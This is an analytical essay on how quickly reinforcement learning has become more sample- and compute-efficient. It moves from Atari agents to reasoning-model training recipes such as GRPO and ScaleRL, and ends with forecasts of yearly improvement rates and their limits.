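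MEME kept Agent57's approach to exploration and mostly changed how the agent learns from what it finds. The most important change was to calculate targets with the current network instead of an older copy, so that information about a rare reward spreads faster. To keep training stable, MEME ignores a step when the network's value is already far from the older copy's and the update would push it further away. It also trains all 32 policies on every policy's experience and replays each step more often.

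### What a doubling time leaves out

The two papers appeared 30 months apart, so a 200-fold reduction means that sample efficiency doubled every 3.9 months. With the median 35-fold reduction, it doubled every 5.8 months. Both doubling times are shorter than Dorner's estimates for Atari, but the baseline was again not optimised for sample efficiency, since Agent57's developers were trying to beat the tester in every game, not to save frames.

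The earlier progress has no doubling time, because DQN never reached RND's score in Montezuma's Revenge. Nobody knows how many frames it would have needed, so the ratio between the two agents' frame counts is undefined. Typical summary scores also hide the change. After 20 billion frames, MuZero's median score was 2,041%, but its score at the fifth percentile of games was 0%, compared with 116% for Agent57. Kapturowski and colleagues add that a budget as small as Atari 100k's encourages researchers to concentrate on games where exploration is easy. A trend fitted to medians therefore misses some of the most important progress on Atari, and it can't predict when a method that fails completely will start to work.

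### Problems that a language model never solves

GRPO provides no learning signal when all the answers in a group are wrong. If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

| Success rate per answer | Groups of 16 with a success | Answers generated per such group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.5% | 20 |
| 1% | 14.9% | 108 |
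| 0.1% | 1.6% | about 1,000 |
| 0% | 0% | – |

Pretraining keeps most problems out of the bottom rows, because a pretrained model doesn't choose its words at random. For the problems that remain there, larger groups help only in proportion to the extra compute they use, and they don't help at all if the true success rate is zero.

### Whether training only sharpens the base model

Researchers study this limit with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards, across several model families, sizes and algorithms. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when k was large. The paper concluded that all the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model, and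 that training makes some of the base model's paths more likely but loses others.

An example with two problems shows how the curves cross. Suppose the base model solves the first problem 50% of the time and the second 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 47.5% of the problems on average and the base model solves 26%. With four attempts, the base model is slightly ahead, and with 256 it solves 99.7% on average while the trained model solves 50%.

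However, pass@k with a large k is a generous test of what a model can already do. Random play finds the first key in Montezuma's Revenge given half a million steps, so by the same standard RND would only have sharpened an ability that random play already had. Raising a success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 is a large gain even if the base model could already find a correct path. The finding that the trained model can no longer solve some problems the base model could is more serious, because it leaves later training with less to build on.

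The main early reply came from ProRL, a 2025 project that trained for much longer than usual. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026), which reviews the dispute, cites prolonged training as one way in which reinforcement learning can expand the set of solvable problems, and the combining of existing skills into new ones as another. (The ceiling that Khatri and colleagues fit to ScaleRL's training curves is a different kind of limit, because it concerns average accuracy.)

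*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tested the claim on individual problems. It selected problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested them after each pass through the training data. A noticeable share became solvable, both among problems like those in the training set and on a separate benchmark. But as training continued, the model stopped solving other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gain. When the model trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

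Some of the newly solved problems may just reflect luck. If the base model's true success rate on a problem is 0.1%, it fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time, and a second set of 256 would contain a success 23% of the time without any training. Giving the base model a second set of attempts would test this. Luck wouldn't explain why the overall pass@256 rose when training concentrated on the hardest problems.

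The answer also seems to depend on the task. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) compared 15 training recipes with the same pretrained model on logic tasks, using up to 128 attempts. On deduction, every recipe beat the pretrained model at every number of attempts. On induction, the pretrained model had nearly caught up by 128 attempts. On analogies, the pretrained model rose from about 10% with one attempt to 65% with 128, while almost every trained model stayed at about 85% throughout, which means those trained models had lost nearly all their variety. They still solved more problems than the pretrained model did.

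The claim that training adds nothing is therefore hard to defend, though ordinary training often adds little on the hardest problems and can leave a model unable to solve others that it could solve before.

### Entropy collapse

One reason for such losses is entropy collapse. Entropy, used earlier to measure the information in a right-or-wrong reward, can also measure how varied the model's next-token choices are. It is the sum of −p × log p over all possible tokens, so it is high when many tokens are likely and zero when only one is possible. Reinforcement learning tends to lower it. Suppose a model uses one valid approach to a problem 90% of the time and another 10%. The common approach supplies most of the rewarded answers, so its probability can rise while the other's falls. Once the rarer approach falls to 1%, 85% of groups of 16 answers contain no example of it, so training can rarely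 reinforce it.

The simplest remedy is a higher sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 turns a 90–10 choice between two tokens into 75–25. But it flattens every choice, including those in the middle of a calculation where only one token is correct. Another option is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model during training for keeping its choices varied. A bonus that is too small doesn't prevent the collapse, and one that is too large makes the text too random.

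Later methods are more selective. According to Yang and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues found that entropy is highest where the model plans or changes direction, and they increase the advantage at those tokens instead of adding a bonus everywhere. Cui and colleagues restrain updates on the few tokens that cause most of the fall in entropy. Decoupled clipping sets the upper and lower limits of PPO's clipping range separately, so the upper limit can be raised to let rare tokens gain more probability in each update.

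Measured gains from general entropy bonuses are small. *Rebellious Student* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and drew 256 answers to each problem from the 2024 and 2026 AIME. Adding an entropy bonus to GRPO made little difference at any k, and results were slightly worse when k was small. DIVER, which encourages whole answers to differ, did somewhat better than GRPO, mainly at large k. The paper's own method, RLRT, did best at every k from 1 to 256. Yang and colleagues note that others have obtained strong results both with and without entropy bonuses, so preserving entropy may matter only in some settings.

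### Novelty bonuses for text

Several methods adapt the game bonuses to language models. In Yang and colleagues' survey, i-MENTOR is the counterpart of RND and MERCI the counterpart of pseudo-counts, and both measure the novelty of a whole line of reasoning. CDE and CD-RLHF instead reward unlikely tokens. This takes little compute, but a model can earn the bonus by writing nonsense, a weakness similar to the problem of the television showing static. i-MENTOR gives its bonus only to wrong answers, so it doesn't push the model away from solutions that work.

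A new screen in Montezuma's Revenge usually means the agent has made progress. In text, new wording often expresses the same approach to a problem, so novelty is a much weaker sign of progress. Some methods base their exploration bonuses on the model's confidence instead. DACE, for example, penalises high confidence on hard problems and rewards it on easy ones. Yang and colleagues found no comparison of these bonuses on a shared benchmark.

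### Restarts, hints and curricula

Restarting from a promising point suits language models better. Irpan's objection to Go-Explore doesn't apply to plain text, because a model can continue from any point in a stored answer. (It still applies to an agent that has already sent an email.)

Starting partway through a solution can save many attempts. In the earlier example of a ten-step solution, where the model gets each step right half the time, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success when they start from the beginning, compared with 88% when they start after seven correct steps. Like Salimans and Chen, R³ starts near the end of a known solution and moves the starting point backwards. FR3E, inspired by Go-Explore, restarts from the points in an answer where the model was least certain, so it doesn't need a known solution.

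Branching from shared text also saves computation. TreePO, another method in the survey, reuses stored calculations for the text that several answers share, which reduces the compute needed for generation by up to 43%. Unlike the pass@k results, this is a direct saving in compute, but it doesn't reduce the number of answers needed.

The starting text can come from a different model. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) has an auxiliary model write the first few steps and trains the main model to finish the solution. The aim is to put the main model in situations it would rarely reach by itself, so even a weaker auxiliary model may be useful.

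Hints go further by adding information the model lacks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated attempts to find problems at or beyond the limit of the model's ability, gives it a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 improved for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. This is consistent with the 2025 result, since the new reasoning came partly from the teacher. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) objects that such help, particularly complete solutions, is expensive and hard to supply at scale.

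Curricula change the reward or the order of problems. E2H moves from easy problems to hard ones, DARS gives hard problems more attempts, and BAPO returns to them later. DELTA-Code first rewards a program for each test it passes and only later requires it to pass them all. If one program in a group passes 3 of 10 tests and the others pass none, the model can learn from the first reward but not from the second, which gives every program zero.

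*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* proposes a method closer to Agent57's family of policies. The method trains separate explorer models from the same base model, then trains the main model on the answers they find. The main model can learn from unusual solutions without exploring as widely itself. However, the explorers also use compute, which would be missed by counting only the main model's own answers.

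## How much language-model training recipes have improved so far

Dorner could track Atari agents over several years because their developers tested them on the same games. Language-model reinforcement learning has no comparable record, since developers start from different models, train on different problems and report resource use in different units. The closest substitute is a 2025 study in which Khatri and colleagues ran several companies' training recipes on one model. A recipe is the full set of training choices, such as the update rule, batch size and handling of old answers. Their results suggest that the newest recipe needs about half as much compute as an older one to reach a middling score, but the ratio depends heavily on the score chosen.

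### A learning curve with a ceiling

The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of its runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Polaris-53K, a set of mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues held back 1,000 of the problems, and after every 100 updates the model answered each of them 16 times. They describe how the pass rate R, the share of these answers that are correct, depends on training compute C:

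R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. At three times C_mid, a model has made 75% of its possible gain if B is 1, and 90% if B is 2.

Researchers usually fit pretraining results with a power law. Khatri and colleagues fit one to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, leaving out the earliest hours, and it predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%. The S-shaped curve predicted 64.5%, and the run leveled off near 65%.

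Rearranging the equation gives the compute needed for a chosen pass rate:

C = C_mid × [(R − R₀) / (A − R)]^(1/B)

Khatri and colleagues fitted their own recipe, ScaleRL, at several batch sizes. With 768 answers per batch, C_mid is 2,542 GPU-hours, B is 1.92 and A is 61%. With 2,048 answers, the values are 10,909, 1.70 and 64.5%. If both versions start at 20%, the small-batch version needs 2,542 × (0.30 / 0.11)^(1/1.92), or about 4,300 GPU-hours, to reach 50%, and the large-batch version needs 10,909 × (0.30 / 0.145)^(1/1.70), or about 16,700.

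| Target pass rate | 768 answers per batch | 2,048 answers per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,300 GPU-hours | 16,700 GPU-hours |
| 60% | 17,400 GPU-hours | 39,400 GPU-hours |
| 62% | Never | 57,000 GPU-hours |

Small batches are about four times as efficient at reaching 50%, but they can't reach 62%. In their conference slides, Khatri and colleagues stress that longer training can't make up for a recipe's low ceiling. Efficiency figures near a ceiling are sensitive to small errors in estimating it. Based on three repeated runs of ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues allow an error of 2 percentage points in the ceiling, A. If the small-batch ceiling were 60%, small batches would never reach 60% either.

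Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* describes scaling laws for reinforcement learning as much messier than those for pretraining. Each curve applies to one training run with one set of choices, so a new recipe needs a new curve.

### Five recipes on one model

Khatri and colleagues compared ScaleRL with their own versions of four published recipes. All five date from the same year.

| Recipe | Published in 2025 | Update rule | Arrangement of generators and trainers |
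|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | January | GRPO | Large batch split into successive updates |
| DAPO | March | GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | Large batch split into successive updates |
| Magistral, from the company Mistral | June | Much as in DAPO | PipelineRL |
| MiniMax | June | CISPO, with a high-precision last layer | Large batch split into successive updates |
| ScaleRL | October | CISPO, with a high-precision last layer | PipelineRL |

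ScaleRL, which Khatri and colleagues present as a combination of existing methods, is close to MiniMax's update rule running on Magistral's system, plus smaller choices such as permanently dropping problems the model already solves at least 90% of the time. It had the highest fitted ceiling, 61%, and both its curve and MiniMax's correctly predicted the results of longer runs. The DeepSeek recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many answers were cut off by the length limit.

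One of the largest single gains came more from fixing a numerical precision problem than from improving how the model learns. Calculating the last layer with 32-bit numbers reduced the mismatch between generators and trainers and raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%.

Other gains depend on settings that are hard to get right. With DAPO's update rule, Khatri and colleagues found that raising the upper clipping limit from 0.26 to 0.27 lowered the ceiling from 53% to 48%. DAPO's developers had used 0.28 on a different model. Khatri and colleagues used 0.26 for the DAPO recipe in their comparison, but a developer who copied the published 0.28 might have concluded that the method was much worse. CISPO gave nearly the same results over a wide range of clipping limits.

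The gains also overlap. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component of ScaleRL at a time, nearly every version reached the same ceiling within the margin of error, even the one without the precision fix. Going back to DAPO's update rule mainly made the curve less steep, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77. If the midpoint stayed the same, reaching 90% of the possible gain would take about 16% more compute. The precision fix still helped when they trained a much larger model, Llama-4 Scout.

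It is therefore unclear which choices raise a ceiling. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) includes training data, the quality of the automatic checker and the model's architecture among those that can, and lists the update rule and numerical precision among those that more directly affect efficiency. This fits the tests in which Khatri and colleagues removed components from ScaleRL, but not their earlier tests, which added components to a weaker recipe. One explanation is that an unstable run levels off early, so the instability shows up in the fitted curve as a low ceiling.

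The starting model mattered about as much as the recipe. Under ScaleRL, Scout's fitted performance ceiling was 71%, 10 points above the 8-billion-parameter model's, and Scout passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

### A rough estimate of the saving

How much less compute does ScaleRL need than an older recipe at the same score? Suppose that the older recipe has a ceiling of 53%, the better of the two values for DAPO's update rule, and otherwise has the same curve as ScaleRL. The starting pass rate then cancels out, and the ratio of compute is

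[(0.61 − R) / (0.53 − R)]^(1/1.92)

DAPO appeared about seven months before ScaleRL, so each ratio can also be turned into a doubling time for compute efficiency.

| Target pass rate | Older recipe's compute relative to ScaleRL's | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1.4 times | 13 months |
| 50% | 2.0 times | 7 months |
| 52% | 3.1 times | 4 months |
| 55% | The older recipe never gets there | – |

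These estimates rest on the strong assumption that the curves are otherwise identical. They leave out the GPU time that PipelineRL saves, so the advantage over the complete DAPO recipe could be larger. But Khatri and colleagues mention that the precision fix raised the ceiling without improving efficiency, which would make the advantage at low scores smaller.

The slopes of the published curves give a second estimate. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts ScaleRL's slope at more than twice GRPO's when compute is on a logarithmic scale. Khatri and colleagues' fits start at about 1,500 GPU-hours, and their GRPO run did not deteriorate until about 6,000, a fourfold increase. If the two recipes scored the same at 1,500 hours, a slope twice as steep would bring ScaleRL to GRPO's 6,000-hour score with a twofold increase, to 3,000 hours, which is again half the compute.

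A factor of about two at a 50% pass rate therefore seems reasonable. But the doubling times in the table range from 4 to 13 months, even though they all describe the same two curves. Dorner's estimates also varied with the target score, but he drew on years of results from many groups.

There are other reasons not to infer a trend from these results. The five recipes span nine months, and one team implemented them all on one model of 8 billion parameters and one set of mathematics problems. That team also tuned its own recipe, ScaleRL, on the same set-up, as BBF's developers did on Atari 100k. It made some effort to be fair to the other recipes, for example by giving DAPO and MiniMax larger batches to make up for discarded problems, but ScaleRL's advantage might still be different on a model not used to design it. Much of the gain also came from removing instability and combining existing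 methods, which, like retuning Rainbow for short runs, is worth doing but mostly can't be repeated.

### What later scaling studies add

Several studies from 2026 extend this work. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the S-curve's plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. Some therefore use a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

R = R₀ + b × log(C / C_ref)

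Here C_ref is a reference amount of compute, R₀ is now the pass rate at that amount, and b is the slope. Both laws fitted the training data very well. In mathematics, predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting. They were less reliable in programming and planning, where training was noisier. Khatri and colleagues also extended their 100,000-hour run to twice the compute used for fitting. However, a straight line can't show a ceiling, so someone comparing two recipes on short runs may still pick the one that stops improving first.

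*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the same approximation to study the effect of the starting model. A model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text, strongly predicted its pass rate after reinforcement learning. The correlation was between −0.93 and −0.99, and was stronger with more reinforcement learning compute. Models pretrained on more tokens improved faster. For models with 20 million parameters, the only size with enough data to fit the full S-curve, pretraining loss also predicted the curve's ceiling. These models are tiny by current standards, but the result agrees with the OLMo and Qwen experiments.

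*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws as training compute grows. A recipe compared at a large compute budget can therefore be at a disadvantage if its settings were chosen for a small one. In October 2026, the study still described existing work on such laws as scarce.

These laws help to plan a training run. To measure progress, researchers would also need to rerun the old recipes, properly tuned, each time a new one appears.

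### Faster generation or better learning, but rarely both

The survey by Gholipour and colleagues shows why overall progress can't be estimated by combining the gains that individual papers report. They screened 150 candidate works published between January 2024 and September 2026 and compared 80 methods in detail. Some methods reduce the computing time needed to generate each answer, such as by better scheduling, while others reduce the number of answers needed, such as by skipping problems that the model always solves. Only 12 of the 80 methods (15%) have measured gains of both kinds.

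But a change of either kind can affect both quantities. The total time is the number of training steps multiplied by the average time per step. If an asynchronous system halves the time per step, but training on its older data takes 30% more steps, the real speed-up is 2 / 1.3 = 1.54. A paper that measured only throughput would report a speed-up of 2. Problem selection can have the opposite effect. GPS needed fewer steps than random selection, but each step took longer because the answers were longer.

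Reported speedups can't simply be multiplied, even when each is correct. Suppose one method makes training 1.5 times as fast by cutting off very long answers, and another makes it 1.5 times as fast by letting GPUs do other work while those answers finish. Together they would make training less than 2.25 times as fast, because they remove much of the same waiting. Until more papers report the compute needed to reach a fixed quality, as Gholipour and colleagues recommend, we can't tell from the published gains how much compute efficiency has improved across the field, or even whether a typical reported gain remains when both effects are counted.

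### Ord's estimate of the returns to compute

Companies do far larger training runs than these but publish little about them, so Ord had to rely on charts that OpenAI released with its reasoning models in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*. He compares using more compute for reinforcement learning during training with using more for inference, which lets the finished model write longer answers. He concludes that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

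The estimate starts from two charts for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, each covering a hundredfold increase in compute. With more inference, the score on AIME problems rose from about 20% to 80%. With more training, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. The training line is therefore about half as steep, and the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases:

increase in training compute = (increase in inference compute)²

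In a later OpenAI chart covering both o1 and its successor o3, 10,000 times more training raised the score from about 26% to 88%. Ord also found that o3, after about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, needed about a third as many tokens for the same performance, as the formula predicts. The step from o3 to GPT-5 looks similar if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed.

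The figure of 10,000 is rounded. His readings, taken literally, imply that a 60-point gain would need about 4,300 times more training compute on the o1 chart and 7,400 times more on the later one. Small errors in reading a slope cause large errors in these estimates because the slope is in an exponent.

Ord argues that scaling up reinforcement learning was good value at first only because companies started with so little of it. When reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. When the two cost the same, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as high. He thinks leading companies were close to spending equal amounts on the two in late 2025.

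Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the data are too thin for such a strong conclusion. The slopes come from a few points on one company's charts, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the original. However, Ord cites a later version of the o1 charts with relative values, which supports his reading of a hundredfold increase. Epoch AI's more important objection is that better algorithms can change the slope. OpenAI had little reason to save reinforcement learning compute when it was a small part of the budget, so there has probably been considerable progress since o1 and o3.

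The comparison between ScaleRL and GRPO shows how much a better recipe could matter. If the training slope doubled, it would equal the inference slope, and Ord's figure of 10,000 would fall to 100. But the runs in that comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and ScaleRL's curve flattens out. Epoch AI also expects much of the progress to have come from better and more varied tasks. Developers have to build these tasks, and the gains from them wouldn't show up in a comparison of recipes on a fixed set of problems.

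Epoch AI has one comparison at a fixed score. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months, which means it halved about every five months. This is the cost of using a model, not of training one. Better pretraining and better reinforcement learning could both have lowered it, and the figures don't separate their effects.

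The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees that algorithms have probably improved substantially, but considers the public evidence weak. Many papers claim large improvements, but he finds it hard to be confident in their results. Comparing released models doesn't resolve this, because outsiders can't tell, for example, how much of the large improvement from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from reinforcement learning algorithms. He has two reasons for expecting progress, though neither is enough to estimate its rate. The main one is that companies have a strong incentive to find improvements, because reinforcement learning has been working well. He also expects some improvements developed for pretraining, such as better architectures and optimisers, to make reinforcement learning more sample-efficient.

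## What rate of improvement the history suggests

Taken at face value, the game record suggests that the number of samples agents need falls by about half each year. For reinforcement learning on language models, a better central guess seems to be that sample efficiency improves about 1.7 times a year and compute efficiency about 1.5 times. The evidence is compatible with anything from almost no improvement to a threefold improvement each year.

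If efficiency doubles every T months, it grows each year by a factor of

2^(12/T)

If sample efficiency doubles every 10 months, the same result takes 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3 times fewer samples a year later. The table converts Dorner's ranges of doubling times to yearly factors in the same way.

| Domain | Doubling time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | 10 to 18 months | 2.3 to 1.6 |
| Control from states | 5 to 24 months | 5.3 to 1.4 |
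| Control from pixels | 4 to 9 months | 8 to 2.5 |

The estimate for DQN's score on Atari and the average for control from states are both 11 months, or 2.1 times a year.

### Image recognition and language-model pretraining

Most estimates for other kinds of machine learning are similar. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects four estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed result has fallen. Erdil and Besiroglu studied image recognition, and Ho and colleagues studied the pretraining of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The other two estimates come from work led by Gundlach. One covers pretraining but counts only gains that don't depend on the size of the training run. The other covers the compute needed to run a finished model, which Gundlach and colleagues inferred from falling prices after subtracting hardware improvements.

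| What fell | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Game steps to reach DQN's Atari score (Dorner) | 2.1 | 1.6 to 2.3 at other scores |
| Compute to match AlexNet (Hernandez and Brown) | 1.7 | – |
| Compute for image recognition (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 |
| Pretraining compute (Ho and colleagues) | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Pretraining compute, scale-independent gains only (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.1 | – |
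| Compute to run a model at a fixed score on science questions (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 |

The four rates range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year on the logarithmic scale that Tadepalli uses, so the highest is more than ten times the lowest. After five years, the lowest rate would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.6 and the highest by a factor of nearly 350. Tadepalli puts half the weight on the estimate for running models and a sixth on each of the others, and gets a combined improvement of 2.5 times a year, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 7.5.

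Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the largest training runs. They account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of about 2.2 a year, which is close to the other estimates. But changes whose benefit depends on scale contribute a factor of 2,700 to that gain, and the rest contribute a factor of 2.6. A developer whose training runs had stayed small would therefore have gained far less. Measured progress also depends on scale in Atari, where the rankings of agents reverse between small and large budgets.

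*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives a somewhat higher rate. Mertens and colleagues compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, estimating how scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, depended on training compute, release period and developer. Because of progress shared across the field, models from the last period needed 7.5 times less compute than models from the first to reach the same score. The midpoints of those periods are about 19.5 months apart, so the compute needed fell by a factor of roughly 3.5 a year. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from model size and the amount of training text, so their figure may include gains from reinforcement learning without counting the compute used for it.

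Their results also depend heavily on which models are considered. The least compute any major developer used to reach a low score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period, or nearly 8,000-fold if smaller developers are included. Some of these small models may have learned from the output of larger ones, whose training compute isn't counted. Among the best models, by contrast, compute explains 80% to 90% of performance, and the compute used for the top model grew almost 5,000-fold. Algorithmic progress can therefore greatly reduce the compute needed to match an old result while contributing only modestly to the best new one. Doubling times for sample efficiency measure only the first effect.

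Progress also comes in jumps that a yearly average doesn't show. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match the scores of the first reasoning models. The central estimate was about 10 times as much, with a range of 1 to 100 times. At Ho and colleagues' rate, pretraining would take more than two years to improve that much. About half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from letting the finished model write longer answers, which leaves a factor of roughly 3 for the training itself. But introducing reinforcement learning for reasoning was a single step, and its size is little evidence of how fast the method has improved since.

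### What more research effort brings

Far more people and money now go into language models than went into Atari agents, so the old rate might be too low. To adjust for this, one needs to know how much progress extra research brings. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimate exactly that for sample efficiency in reinforcement learning. They use a model from the economics of growth:

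growth rate of efficiency = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the current efficiency, I is research effort and θ is a constant. A larger λ means extra effort speeds up progress more, and a larger β means the difficulty of finding further gains rises faster. The ratio r = λ / β is the return to research effort. When effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, efficiency doubles r times each time effort doubles.

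Erdil and colleagues estimate r at 1.58 for reinforcement learning, with a 90% interval of 0.46 to 3.67. At the central estimate, doubling research effort eventually triples sample efficiency.

The estimate uses only one observation, which is too little to test whether the growth model fits. It measures progress by Dorner's 11-month doubling time for sample efficiency, and effort by the number of people who published papers on reinforcement learning. Dividing the growth rate of sample efficiency by that of the number of authors gives 1.66, which implies that the number of authors grew by about 58% a year. Many of those authors weren't trying to save samples, and the count ignores growth in the compute available for experiments.

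Computer chess shows how large the error could be. For the program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of efficiency and a daily record of the tests its developers ran. Dividing the growth rates gave a return of 2.4, but fitting the full history gave 0.83. If the ratio of growth rates for reinforcement learning is too high by the same factor, the true return is about 0.6.

The implied rate of progress depends just as much on how current effort is measured. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's staff growth of about 2.3 times a year since late 2022. If research effort on sample efficiency grew that fast, the central return of 1.58 would imply progress of 3.7 times a year, and the ends of the interval would imply 1.5 and 21 times. Tadepalli also reports that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23% a year. At that rate, the central return implies progress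 of just 1.4 times a year.

In this model, the long-run rate of progress depends on how fast research effort grows, not on how large it is. If effort doubles once and then grows at its earlier rate, efficiency rises faster for a while, until it is three times as high as it would otherwise have been, and then progress returns to its earlier pace. If effort stops growing, progress slows as gains become harder to find. Today's greater effort therefore supports faster long-run progress than in the 2010s only if effort is also growing faster than it did then.

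### From the game rate to a rate for language models

The adjustments below are all judgements, informed by the game and language-model results but not measured. Each one multiplies the number of times efficiency doubles per year, so a factor of 0.8 means 20% fewer doublings.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings a year on Atari | 0.67 | 1.09 | 1.20 |
| One-off tuning gains | × 0.65 | × 0.8 | × 0.9 |
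| Choice of popular benchmarks | × 0.8 | × 0.9 | × 0.95 |
| Gains that pretraining already supplies | × 0.5 | × 0.7 | × 0.9 |
| Faster growth in research effort | × 1 | × 1.4 | × 1.8 |
| **Yearly factor in samples** | **1.1** | **1.7** | **3.2** |
| Samples bought with extra compute | × 0.5 | × 0.7 | × 0.9 |
| **Yearly factor in compute** | **1.1** | **1.5** | **2.8** |

Excluding a one-off tenfold gain from tuning removes 37% of the halvings in data needed between DQN and EfficientZero, which is roughly the low case. Dorner's estimates probably need a smaller discount, because they use all 57 Atari games, while the versions of Rainbow retuned for short runs were tested on the 26-game benchmark.

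The discount for popular benchmarks is small because nobody has measured the bias. It should also depend on the task being forecast. Developers of language models concentrate on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, much as earlier researchers concentrated on games where agents kept improving. Forecasts for those subjects need little discount, but more is needed for tasks such as creative writing.

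An estimated 55% of the progress in control from pixels came from shortening the vision stage of learning, and a language model has no comparable stage left to shorten. That supports halving the rate of improvement. However, agents that learned from states progressed steadily, which is a reason for a smaller cut.

The only upward adjustment is for research effort. OpenAI's staff has grown nearly twice as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as the number of reinforcement learning authors did, and the high case assumes that sample efficiency improves proportionally faster. The low case omits this adjustment because staff numbers across the sector have grown more slowly than the number of those authors did. Dorner expected that commercial use could speed up progress considerably by giving researchers a stronger reason to save samples.

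The last adjustment converts samples into compute. Nearly all of Rainbow's saving in samples over DQN was also a saving in compute. From DQN to BBF, the total number of updates went through only 44% as many halvings as the number of environment steps, and each of BBF's updates used a much larger network. The compute saved in training a language model therefore depends on whether its developers find improvements more like Rainbow's or more like BBF's.

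The outer columns are probably too far apart, because it is unlikely that all the low judgements, or all the high ones, are right at once. Even so, the true near-term rate may fall outside them. The comparison between ScaleRL and an older recipe implied a doubling time of about 7 months at one target score, or a 3.3-fold improvement a year, which is above the high case for compute. But that figure comes from one comparison, soon after companies began training reasoning models this way, when easy improvements were probably still common.

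### Where the trend has to stop

No exponential fall in sample use can continue indefinitely. On Walker Walk, a task in which a simulated body learns to walk from camera images, the number of samples needed to score 400 points halved every 5 months. Dorner points out that if this trend continued, an agent would learn the task from a single sample within six and a half years. Six and a half years is 15.6 halvings, so the record at the time must have been about 50,000 samples. A single sample shows only the effect of one action in one situation, which can't teach an agent to walk reliably.

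Language models start much further from such a limit. Reducing R1-Zero's 5.3 million training answers to one would take about 22 halvings, or 19 to 33 years at the Atari rates. Other limits would probably apply sooner, and two rough calculations give an idea of where.

The first concerns the variety of problems. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, about 2,000 problems were nearly as effective as 50,000. If a model had to attempt each of 2,000 problems once, giving 16 answers to each, it would need 32,000 answers. This is about 170 times fewer than R1-Zero used, a reduction that would take 6 to 11 years at the Atari rates.

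The amount of information in a reward sets another limit. Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers, which together hold 208 bits. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most 1 bit, so determining all 13 numbers from such rewards would take at least 208 answers. Many settings might work equally well, in which case fewer bits would be enough. Feedback on every token, or a written solution, would also reduce the number of answers needed. But teaching a model something it isn't already close to doing should take far more information than this small adjustment did.

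With language models, the number of samples needed to reach a fixed score can also drop to zero, because a new base model may reach that score before any reinforcement learning. The doubling time is then meaningless unless researchers raise the target score.

### When compute stops growing tenfold

OpenAI said that it trained o3, released four months after o1, with ten times as much compute. Epoch AI, in a 2025 analysis, took this to refer to reinforcement learning and concluded that such growth couldn't last long, because reinforcement learning would soon use as much compute as the largest training runs. Growth would then slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute overall.

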